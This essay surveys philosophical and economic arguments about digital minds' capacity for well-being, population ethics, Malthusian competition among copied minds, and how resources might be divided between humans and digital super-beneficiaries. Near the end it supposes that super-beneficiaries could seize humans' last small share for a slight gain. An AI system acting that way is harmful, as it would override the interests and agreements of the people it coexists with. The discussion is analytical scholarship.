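On the middle estimate, each doubling in size would increase a mind's range by only about 14%, but these gains compound over many doublings. A mind that used one person's share of the Virgo Supercluster, equal to 10²⁸ human brains, would have about 150,000 times the range of a human mind.

But a curve drawn through two species is a very weak basis for such a prediction. Rethink Priorities rejects relying on neuron counts alone and calls its estimates placeholders. These estimates also compare animals with the average person in full health, who is far from ecstatic.

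Evolution might also have hidden a real connection between brain size and strength of feeling. If a larger brain automatically felt everything more strongly, an animal with one might overreact to every scratch. Natural selection would then favour animals whose feelings were weaker or whose bodies responded less to them. A designer who wanted strong pleasures would have no reason to weaken them, so designed minds might gain much more from size than animals have.

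There is also a little evidence from today's AI systems. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews a study in which Ren and colleagues had language models compare interactions and pick the one that made them "more happy / less sad". Larger, more capable models ranked the interactions more consistently. Ren and colleagues took no position on whether the models feel anything. Even if the models do, a consistent ranking cannot show how much better the top interaction feels than the bottom one.

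### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. It asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital minds' well-being would, ten years after its creation, belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%.

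Many respondents gave low answers because they thought that ten years was too short, or that companies would earn more from large numbers of smaller systems. Neither of these practical reasons counts against such minds in a very rich civilisation in the distant future. The sample probably also included too many people who consider digital minds important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge.

Other reasons would still apply in the long run. Some respondents expected capacity for well-being to grow more slowly than computing power, because a larger mind might distinguish more finely between similar states without feeling any of them more strongly. If capacity grows as s^p, a mind with 1,000 times human capacity needs the hardware of a thousand human brains when p is 1, a million when p is 0.5, and about 10¹⁶ when p is 0.185, the middle figure for chickens. By Bostrom's estimates, a single star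 could still power a mind of that last size, but no company could build one within a decade.

Other respondents saw no clear upper limit on a mind's capacity for well-being once it is free of biological constraints. They pointed out that humans may already have vastly more of this capacity than insects. Caviola and Saad also report the view that the answer may be all or nothing, since even a few enormous minds could account for most of the total. This may help explain why the mean was three times the median.

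### Comparing unlike minds

A few respondents doubted that it makes sense to say one mind has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) mainly estimated the number of future digital minds rather than their total well-being. Estimating well-being would require some idea of how these minds think, and theories of well-being could disagree even about the same future.

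The difficulty of comparing strength between minds is clearest for preferences. In standard decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that they fit an agent's choices, including choices between gambles. If all the numbers are multiplied by 1,000, they still fit the same choices. An agent's behaviour can therefore show that it wants one thing much more than another, but not that it wants anything more than a different agent does.

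Comparing the strength of two agents' preferences requires an additional rule. One option is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, for example by setting each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Rules of this kind mostly prevent any mind from counting for more because its preferences are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person, and that such rules leave out emotions, which people normally use to judge how much someone wants something. Powerful agents might also refuse to cooperate on these terms. Giving more weight to agents with more bargaining power would solve that problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes too close to "might makes right". Mathers objects that none of this gives much reason to think digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans. The objection seems fair, because although emotion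 and complexity may affect the strength of a preference, nobody has worked out by how much.

Mathers raises a similar doubt about pleasure. It is hard to explain what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's. He thinks one of the best explanations implies that all minds capable of pleasure share the same maximum intensity. If so, no amount of hardware could give a mind a more intense pleasure than the most intense one a human can feel. A larger mind could at most have that pleasure more often, or have more of it in the sense of Shulman and Bostrom's footnote.

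If all minds could feel equally intense pleasure and pain at their maximum, the results for simple minds would be odd. Michael, a commenter on Mathers's post, imagined minds that can only be in extreme pain or no pain at all. By the same reasoning, a tiny program whose pleasure was either on or off would feel as good, whenever it was on, as a human does at the best moment of their life. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that the program feels anything, but would then need a reason other than its maximum.

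Michael also pointed out that the best and worst experiences might not be equally far from neutral. Suppose that one person's worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense. Then the two people can't have both equal greatest pleasures and equal worst suffering. If their greatest pleasures are equal, the second person's worst suffering is twice as intense as the first's, and if their worst suffering is equal, the second person's greatest pleasure is half as intense. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of his proposal.

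Michael's main reply was that minds can be compared through a series of small changes. Two identical brains should have equally intense experiences. If someone then makes the pain neurons in one less sensitive and gives both the same injury, that brain presumably feels less pain. Engineers could similarly copy a human brain and change the copy step by step, with each change designed to make its pleasures stronger. The final mind might be very unlike a human one, but a chain of comparisons would connect the two.

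Mathers doubted even the starting point, because he thought that identical brains in different bodies or environments might not feel the same pain. Michael admitted that a chain like this might show that the final mind's pleasures are stronger without showing how much stronger. He also admitted that if some changes strengthened a feeling while others weakened it, there might be no fact about the overall effect. These limits make it hard to tell whether p is 0.5 or 1.5, since both values imply that a larger mind is better off.

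One could try to measure each step by asking the mind how much the change has improved its pleasures. Someone who gradually enlarged their own mind could answer from experience, but Michael was unsure that the answers would be valid. At each step, the person would also have to judge an earlier pleasure from memory, with a brain that had worked differently when they felt it.

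## More minds instead of richer minds

If it's unclear whether a larger mind would be much better off, the same hardware could instead run more minds of a kind that already lives well. Total well-being could then keep growing, as in the earlier example of twenty-five people, even though extra resources add less and less to each mind's well-being.

### Why the total keeps growing

Suppose that a civilisation has R units of resources and divides them equally among as many minds as it likes. Let s be the cost of a life just worth living, and suppose that a mind with a budget of c has ln(c/s) points of well-being, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the economists' formula with γ = 1, so each doubling of the budget adds 0.69 points. The civilisation can afford R/c minds, so

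total well-being = (R/c) · ln(c/s)

A larger budget per mind makes each mind better off but leaves room for fewer minds. Raising the budget by 1% adds about 0.01 points to each mind's well-being and reduces the number of minds by about 1%. The gain and the loss cancel out when each mind has 1 point, since 1% of 1 point is 0.01. The derivative of total well-being with respect to c is R(1 − ln(c/s))/c², which is zero when ln(c/s) = 1. The best budget is therefore c = e·s, or about 2.72 times the resources needed for a life just worth living, and total well-being is then R/(e·s).

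The table shows the results for a million units of resources when s is one unit.

| Budget per mind | Number of minds | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 921 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 46,052 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 230,259 |
| 2.72 | 367,879 | 1 | 367,879 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 0.69 | 346,574 |
| 1 | 1 million | 0 | 0 |

The best budget per mind is the same however large R is. With two million units, the civilisation would do best to run about 736,000 minds on 2.72 units each. Total well-being would double, but no mind would be better off than before.

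The same thing happens when each mind's well-being has a ceiling. If γ is 2, the best budget is two units per mind, which gives each mind half a point of well-being, for a total of R/4.

The total would stop keeping pace with resources if minds needed something in fixed supply, or if they cared about outranking one another.

The formula also supports Mathers's objection that a large number of digital minds isn't evidence of efficiency. The well-being per unit of resources is 1/(e·s), which doesn't depend on R or the number of minds.

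Digital minds would be more efficient if s were lower for them, and halving s would increase the total as much as doubling R. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. They imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 times as much life. Mathers notes that they cite no source for this expectation and give little argument for it beyond the falling price of hardware.

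### Why growth might make nobody richer

Market competition could also produce a growing population in which no individual gets richer. If a digital worker earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy. The copies compete for work, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running another copy. Hanson, in an extract from *The Age of Em* on the economics website Econlib, compares this to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

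Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would have three parts: the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the job. The training share could be tiny. If training one mind costs a million dollars and a million copies do the job, each copy must earn one extra dollar to cover the training. Exceptional ability would no longer bring high pay, because employers could copy the best worker.

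This prediction depends on enough minds agreeing to be copied and not organising to avoid competing. Hanson also accepts that minimum wage laws could keep wages higher. Shulman and Bostrom expect a similar result if people keep building hardware and minds while it is profitable, until natural resources become scarce.

A shortage of other equipment could push wages down further. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if the number of workers grows much faster than the stock of machines and buildings, each additional worker adds less to output. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of capital and labour, and employers pay each worker what one more worker would add. With a hundred times as many workers and the same capital, output would be ten times as large, but each worker would earn a tenth as much.

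The owners of the capital would get much richer in this example. Hanson similarly suggested on Econlib that the small minority of future people who are not robots might keep a high standard of living while most of humanity's descendants live near subsistence. He has tried to make this less frightening by pointing out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at about that level. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this does not reassure people, and asked readers to imagine a middle-class American's child destined to earn a subsistence wage.

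Competition drives a worker's budget towards the cost of keeping it working, and competition alone gives employers no reason to stop at the budget that maximises total well-being. How bad such wages would be depends on the mind, because keeping it working could cost more or less than giving it a life just worth living. If it cost 10% less, each mind in the earlier formula would have about −0.1 points, and adding more minds would lower the total. But a mind designed to enjoy its work might have an excellent life on a budget that covered only its hardware.

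It could also make lives very short. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. The number of minds alive at any time would stay the same, but there would be many more deaths. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts a life short, the extra deaths would be a further harm.

### Whether a larger population is a better one

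On the total view, the best population in the table is the one with 367,879 minds, though each would have much more well-being if it had more resources. This is a mild version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. But if minds could be as efficient as the one that gets 1,000 points from a single unit of resources, the best population would be both large and extremely happy.

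*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) explains that critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by counting only well-being above some positive level. If that level is k points, the best budget per mind in the formula rises to e^(1+k) times s. When k is 2, the best use of a million units would be to support about 50,000 minds with 3 points each. Doubling the resources would still double the value. The drawback is that creating someone with 1 point would make the world worse, even though their life would be good for them.

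The average view, on which the value of a population is its average well-being, seems to give a very different answer. If nobody else existed, it would be best to give all resources to a single mind, which would have 13.8 points of well-being. Doubling its resources would add only 0.69 points.

But many other beings do exist, and Tarsney and Thomas show that a large enough population of them makes the average view behave like a critical-level view. Suppose that Z beings with an average well-being of a will exist whatever anyone does. Adding n minds with well-being w changes the average by

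n(w − a)/(Z + n)

As long as n is tiny compared with Z, adding minds hardly changes the denominator, so the benefit is nearly proportional to n. The average a serves as the critical level.

Their main example has ten billion people with 1 point of well-being each. One could raise all of them to 2 points or create new people with 1.5 points each. If nobody else exists, the average view favours raising the existing people, however many new people could be created. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020), gives a formula for how many unaffected beings it would take to reverse this. For a trillion new people, about 3.4 billion unaffected beings with an average well-being of zero would be enough.

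The real number is certainly much larger if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Even if each counts only in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, together they count as much as about 10¹³ humans.

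A future with digital minds could be larger still, since Bostrom estimates that it could contain 10⁵² lives of a hundred subjective years each. There are too few past animals to keep the benefit proportional to n over that whole range. Once there were as many new minds as other beings, the average would have risen halfway from a to w, and further minds could add at most the other half. The benefit would remain proportional only if there were vast populations elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is probably at least 100 times as large as the part anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. They admit that this is speculative.

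The well-being of those distant beings would then affect what people here should do. If their average were 10 points, a million units of resources would do the most good if divided among about seventeen very rich minds. If their average were slightly below zero, creating lives slightly worse than not existing could count as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas think a slightly negative average is likely if most of these beings are small animals that die young.

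One response is to ignore everyone whom present choices can't affect, including people in the past. Tarsney and Thomas argue that this makes people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the highest average well-being from their own time onwards. Ann can create either a person with 0 points who will die before Ben chooses, or a person with −1 who will live after he chooses. Ben will then create either three people with 5 points each or one person with 6. If Ann creates the person with 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one with 6, which gives an average of 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the person with −1, Ben includes that person and creates the three with 5, which gives 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person with −1, although the person with 0 and the three with 5 would have been better by both their counts.

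Person-affecting views can make value depend even less on resources. If ten billion existing people share all the resources and the amount doubles, the only gain that counts is 0.69 points for each of them, no matter how many happy new minds the extra resources could have supported.

Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict view of this kind gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Climate policy affects who will be born, so the people harmed by a bad policy might not have existed under a better one. Mathers replies that Shulman and Bostrom treat two claims as one. Someone can say that creating happy people is neutral without saying that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. This seems right, so the climate example does not show that creating happy digital minds is good.

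Once digital minds exist, person-affecting views must count them too. Some versions also give a reason to create happy minds if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness, since the added well-being could make total happiness exceed total suffering.

### Whether copies count

Copying a happy mind may take fewer resources than any other way of adding one. A trillion copies have a trillion times the well-being of the original only if each has its own experiences, as Bostrom argued in the case of the divided copper computer.

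Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, reached a different conclusion about who would have those experiences. He imagined a person lying unconscious next to an exact duplicate while someone swaps bits of their bodies one at a time. No single swap seems to move the person from one place to the other, yet once every bit has been swapped, the two people seem to have changed places. Zuboff concluded that the same person had both bodies all along and would experience waking up in each.

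If he is right, copying a happy person might benefit someone who already exists, so it could count as an improvement even on a person-affecting view. But few people would feel better off if they heard that a copy of them was enjoying a holiday elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy would be a new person.

Even if each copy has its own experiences, a thousand copies might not be a thousand times as valuable as one. A discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* separates this ethical question from the question of how many experiences there are. Another post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, compares ten identical people with ten different people, all equally happy, and suggests many people would think the second group more valuable.

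Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, proposes a view that can explain this preference. On this view, each kind of life or experience adds to the value of the world, but lives of the same kind add less and less as their number grows. The total, average and critical-level views can't explain the preference, because on them the value of a world depends only on how much well-being each person has.

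In a simplified version of the view, lives of one kind with a total well-being of x contribute x/(x + 1). One unit of well-being contributes 0.5, three units contribute 0.75, and the contribution always stays below 1. Three units split equally among three very different kinds contribute 1.5. The full view also treats similar kinds as partly overlapping, so changing the colour of someone's curtains would not make their life a new kind.

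In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a second copy would be worth almost as much as the first. The draft suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. This differs from the view that identical minds share one experience, under which an exact copy would be worthless but a copy with one trivial difference could have full value.

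The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing identical excellent lives with varied ones makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replied that people would prefer a long life with many wonderful experiences to one that repeated the best moment forever, even though some moments would be less good. This reply is convincing only if trade-offs between people work like trade-offs within one life. A person who accepts a slightly worse afternoon gets a varied life in return, but a person with a slightly worse life gets nothing from the variety among other people's lives.

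Another reader suggested that the problem might lie in the theory of well-being. If good lives need relationships between people who differ, a civilisation could not maximise well-being by copying one person. It would have to copy whole communities, which seems less objectionable. *The Reified Referent*, a reply by someone who prioritises reducing suffering, accepts that variety can be useful but warns that valuing it for its own sake could encourage more extreme experiences and less tranquillity.

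### Fairness between groups

In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong proposed a view on which value diminishes within groups rather than within kinds of life. He imagined replacing one happy human with ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Each such replacement raises both total and average well-being, until no humans are left. Hong wanted to explain why that outcome would be worse by appealing only to the value of well-being.

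His group prioritarianism takes each group's total well-being, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and adds up the results to get the value of the world. With the square root, if digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. With a logarithm, humans would get half. With the square root, doubling everyone's resources doubles their well-being but raises the value of the world by only 41%.

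It is hard to say what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, replacing humans one by one is again an improvement. Dividing people into more groups can also raise the value without helping anyone. Under the square-root rule, a group with 1,000 points contributes 31.6, but two groups with 500 points each contribute 44.7. Hong blocks this by saying that populations containing different groups can't be compared. But then a world of humans alone is neither better nor worse than one where humans live alongside flourishing digital minds.

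### A ceiling on moral value

A ceiling on each person's well-being is different from a ceiling on how valuable the world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a future that goes about as well as it realistically could. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with equal chances of those two outcomes.

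On a linear view, the most value a civilisation can achieve is proportional to its resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's potential reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, even if everyone in it had all the well-being they could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value than most others. If they are right, a civilisation would also need to use its resources very well to reach even half of the possible value.

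Many people find this hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily in the solar system. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia. One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that value is bounded.

If the bound applies to the whole universe, though, it makes almost no difference in practice. Suppose that the value of the universe is x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of good in it. If distant civilisations already supply one unit of good and humanity can add at most a millionth of a unit, the second half of humanity's contribution adds less value than the first half, but the difference is less than one part in a million. Because humanity's contribution is so small compared with the total, the value it adds is almost exactly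 proportional to the amount of good it adds. The average view becomes nearly linear in a large world for a similar reason.

A reader of MacAskill's replies pointed out that this could make every contribution worthless in an infinite universe, where every possible kind of experience might already exist infinitely many times. Forethought considers either accepting this conclusion or representing the tiny improvements that remain with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

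A bound could matter in practice if it applied only to the difference that humanity makes and were low enough for humanity to get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank one option above another that gives a better chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

Such a view must also say how to combine good and bad lives. Suppose that a civilisation can produce either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and no bad. With the function x/(x + 1), there are two ways to compare them:

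| Method | Ten good, one bad | Five good, no bad |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the function to good and bad separately, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Subtract bad from good, then apply the function | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Under the separate method, even rare suffering can greatly lower a civilisation's score. If one star's worth of happy lives gets halfway to the ceiling, one star's worth of misery subtracts the same amount. A civilisation with billions of galaxies full of happy lives and a single star system full of misery would score slightly below 0.5. If suffering has no lower bound, or a much lower one, even less suffering would reduce the score that much.

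Limiting how bad suffering can be in total creates another problem, because adding more hardly matters once there is enough of it. Forethought acknowledges that its own view could then favour adding an enormous amount of suffering along with one life barely worth living, and considers such cases the strongest argument against the view.

Subtracting the bad from the good first makes it easier to reach a good future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find the results strange. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equally intense misery would be no better than extinction, because the two would cancel out. Adding one small utopia around a single star would then move that future more than halfway to the best possible one. They conclude that most plausible views are either linear in practice or require a future almost free of bad lives.

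Someone who is unsure whether value is linear or bounded must also decide how much weight to give each view. A simple method is to score extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1 on every view, then average the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the results would depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of linear views on choices about fixed numbers of people by a factor of more than a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods would give linear views more influence than bounded ones, at least when every option is better than extinction.

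## What a small share of resources would be worth to humans

If digital minds can keep turning resources into well-being long after humans have run out of uses for them, humans might lose little by owning almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing the resources of a far richer future:

- A: humans get everything.
- B: super-beneficiaries get everything.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

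*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that, for a total utilitarian, giving humans 0.01% of resources and the rest to digital "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, the same split may be over 90% as desirable as giving humans everything. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats this claim. As Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how astronomical wealth leads to the 90% figure, though they presumably have diminishing returns in mind.

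Shulman and Bostrom treat A as the best option from the human perspective, so they must be comparing all of the resources in A with 0.01% of the same resources in C. If A instead meant a world without digital minds, its economy would be much smaller. Should digital minds make the economy more than 10,000 times as large, humans would be richer with 0.01% of it than with all of the smaller one, and they would prefer C to A. Since the total is the same in both options, how much the 0.01% is worth to humans relative to the whole does depend on how fast returns diminish.

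### From a large fortune to 90%

Let T be the wealth each human would have if humans held everything, as they do under A, measured in multiples of bare subsistence. Under C, each human has T/10,000. If γ is 2, a human with wealth c has well-being u = 1 − 1/c, so each human gets 1 − 1/T points of well-being under A and 1 − 10,000/T under C. Well-being under C is 90% of well-being under A when T is about 100,000.

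With the logarithm (γ = 1), the ratio is ln(T/10,000)/ln(T). If T is 10ⁿ, this simplifies to 1 − 4/n, so it reaches 90% only when T is 10⁴⁰. The table shows the share of the well-being available under A that humans would keep under C.

| T | Proportional to resources | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.01% | 12% | 20% | 46% | 90% |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 28% | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
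| 10¹³ | 0.01% | 37% | 69% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.01% | 40% | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 0.01% | 40% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The fourth row uses the 2003 figures for the Virgo Supercluster, shared among ten billion people, and treats the computing power of one human brain as the subsistence level. The third row fits people who keep their biological bodies better. Bostrom also estimated, more cautiously, that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. Each person alive today would then have enough to support 10¹³ humans, and the logarithm gives 69%.

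Assuming a larger region raises the percentages only a little. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. With that many stars, the same logarithmic calculation gives 88 or 89% for digital humans and 78 to 80% for biological ones. Those figures are close to the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom offered only as a rough possibility.

The result depends far more on the curvature, γ, than on the number of stars. If T is 10²⁸, humans would keep 40% of the benefit with a γ of 0.9 and 99.8% with a γ of 1.1. Estimates of γ from happiness surveys are slightly above 1, which supports Shulman and Bostrom's argument. But the surveys are barely precise enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1, and curves fitted to ordinary incomes may not hold for fortunes of this size.

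If γ is well above 1, the economy need not be astronomically large for a small share to be worth a lot to humans. World output in 2017 was about $17,000 per person, according to Bostrom and colleagues. For 0.01% of output to pay everyone $40,000 a year, output per person would have to reach $400 million, which would take between fourteen and fifteen doublings. At the past century's pace of one doubling every 35 years, that would take about five centuries. Hanson expects an economy of copied human minds to double every year or even every month, so it could take as little as fifteen months.

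All this assumes the number of humans stays near ten billion. If people used their share to have as many children as it could support, each person would be back at subsistence.

### What counts as zero

To say that C is 90% as desirable as A, we must first decide which outcome has zero value. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using gambles, so the claim means that C is as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of the zero-value outcome. That gamble is very different if the zero-value outcome is extinction rather than bare subsistence.

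The table sets zero at subsistence, which can make C look better than it is. When γ is 2 and T is 100,000, C gives each person ten times subsistence. If subsistence costs $500 a year, that is $5,000, less than a third of average output per person in 2017. Someone who set zero at that average would give C a negative score. But if zero is set at extinction, and a life at subsistence is worth one point more, C scores 1.9 and A scores 2, which makes C 95% as desirable as A.

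The choice of zero point matters less when the fortune is astronomical. Under the logarithm, C always gives each human 9.2 points less than A, because 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. At a T of 10²⁸, A is worth 64.5 points more than subsistence. Moving zero up to the 2017 average only lowers C's value from 86% to 85% of A's. Moving it down to extinction could raise that share to 90%, but only if a life at subsistence were about 28 points better than extinction, which is as much as a trillionfold increase in wealth adds under the logarithm.

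If well-being is proportional to resources, moving the zero point of the well-being scale does little to raise C. C would reach 90% only if bare survival were worth nine times as much as everything the fortune could add to it.

### Humans who change themselves

The surveys that suggest a γ near or above 1 describe people with human brains and lifespans. For people who stay that way, the 2020 suggestion is plausible. Bostrom and colleagues think most people's desire for power is also limited. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

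But people may change. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to offer humans extreme longevity, "superhappiness" and greater mental powers, and much faster thinking for those who upload their minds. They argue that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming posthuman. People who take that option may have uses for resources that survey respondents don't have.

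Even so, C might give such a person plenty. Each human's share of the supercluster would be a tenth of a star, which could power 10²⁴ human brains. This is more than enough to run one mind a million times as fast as a human for billions of subjective years. A 0.01% share would be enough for most of what Bostrom hoped for in 2003, unless his "greatly expanded capacities" need a vast amount of hardware.

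The loss is much greater for people who want to live as long as physics allows. Under C, each of them would still get about 10³⁴ subjective years from the supercluster's stored energy, but they could have had 10³⁸. If every year is equally good for them, they would lose 99.99% of the possible benefit.

So the 2003 and 2020 suggestions can both be true if they apply to different people. People who remain much as they are would get nearly everything they can use from a tiny share of resources, while people who enlarge their minds or lengthen their lives without limit would not.

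Both can also be true of the same person. Suppose someone's well-being grows in proportion to their resources up to 10²⁰ times subsistence and then stops growing. Access to the stars would be astronomically good for them, as Bostrom hoped. But they would lose no well-being under C, because 0.01% of a supercluster would still give them 10²⁴ times subsistence, compared with 10²⁸ for the whole supercluster. The two suggestions conflict only if a person's well-being keeps growing in proportion to resources beyond 10²⁴ times subsistence.

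How "desirable" C is may depend on when someone judges it. They might rate it at 90% based on what they want today, then upload, enlarge their mind and find the share far too small. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is from "an ordinary human perspective", which the person who later lives with the result may not share.

### Why an unequal division can suit both sides

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar division between two moral views. Most people might be satisfied with a pleasant, free society in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get almost the best future they could hope for. The utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving up one of the 20 billion galaxies.

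Satiable people who already owned everything would have no selfish reason to agree to this, since giving resources away would not make them better off. But they might agree to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Suppose that A and B are equally likely, and that humans score B as zero. Each side can then expect half the value of its best outcome. If both sides settle on C in advance, humans get 90% of that value and total utilitarians get 99.99%. Humans would refuse only if they thought their chance of getting everything was above 90%. This is why Shulman and Bostrom find it attractive to make C more likely at the expense of both A and B. They add that C is also a hedge against being wrong about morality.

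The two sides may also want different resources. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians don't care where or when well-being occurs, so their share could consist mostly of distant galaxies in the far future, and humans could have resources that are nearby and available soon. Forethought lists these differences in location and patience among the reasons for trade that would remain even in a technologically mature society.

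How much humans would get depends on how the bargaining works. In one standard model, Nash bargaining, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that party would have if the talks failed. Suppose that if the talks failed, humans would be left at subsistence and super-beneficiaries with nothing. Suppose also that super-beneficiaries' well-being is proportional to their resources, and that T is 10²⁸.

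| Human well-being | Humans' share of resources | Humans' share of attainable well-being |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | one part in 10¹⁴ | nearly 100% |
| γ = 1 | 1.6% | 94% |
| Proportional to resources | 50% | 50% |

Humans who are easy to satisfy get a much smaller share but end up with more of what they could hope for. In the first row, each human still has 10¹⁴ times the resources needed for subsistence.

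Bostrom and Shulman give three possible minimum shares for humans, each more generous and, they think, harder to justify than the one before. The smallest is enough for the fantastically good life. The next is one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which would be between 1,000 and 100,000 stars. For ten billion people, that comes to 0.001% of all resources, a tenth of what C gives them. The largest gives humanity a significant fraction, such as 10%. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources and 10¹⁹ stars are reachable, the quadrillionth would give digital humans 85% of attainable well-being, and the 10% share, which is ten thousand times larger, would give them 97%.

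For humans, the difference between a tiny share and no share matters much more than the difference between a tiny share and a large one. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that in a very rich future, ensuring that powerful actors are at least slightly generous is more important than making them as generous as possible. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

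The bargain may be harder to keep than to reach. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they could take humans' last 0.01% for a slight gain, while humans would lose everything. On a simple utilitarian view, they should take it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They compare this to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent, since many people would object to engineering children's values in the same way.

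### When humans also want more

*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, argues that one insatiable preference makes a whole set of preferences insatiable. Someone might need only so much oxygen, for example, but always want to make the world better. This is true of people as well as AIs, but it doesn't show how much either would lose by sharing resources.

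Suppose a person's well-being is 1 − 1/c plus an extra amount, c/10²⁹. If T is 10²⁸, the extra part adds at most 0.1 points, so C still gives the person 91% of the well-being that A would. If the extra part is a hundred times as large, it can add 10 points, and C gives them only 9%. Surveys couldn't detect the extra part in either case, because it would be far too small to notice even at a million times subsistence.

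Forethought warns that such people might bargain very differently after becoming rich. In the first version, nearly all that a person who would otherwise be left at subsistence can gain comes from the satiable part. Nash bargaining gives them about one part in 10¹⁴, which almost fully satisfies them. If they were already that rich and would stay so if the talks failed, they could gain only from the extra part, which grows in proportion to resources. The same model would then give them about half of everything. An early agreement might therefore leave super-beneficiaries with much more, provided that people kept to it.

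Wealth could also reveal insatiable preferences that people never had the means to act on. Forethought suggests that some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Unselfish preferences can be insatiable too. A person who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would find 0.01% of the resources far too little.

When each side's well-being is proportional to its resources, dividing the resources differently can't make both sides better off. If humans have a 30% chance of getting everything, they will accept no less than 30% of the resources, and the other side will offer no more. Forethought thinks mutual gains are especially unlikely in this case, except where the same resources can serve both sides. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose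 members have both.

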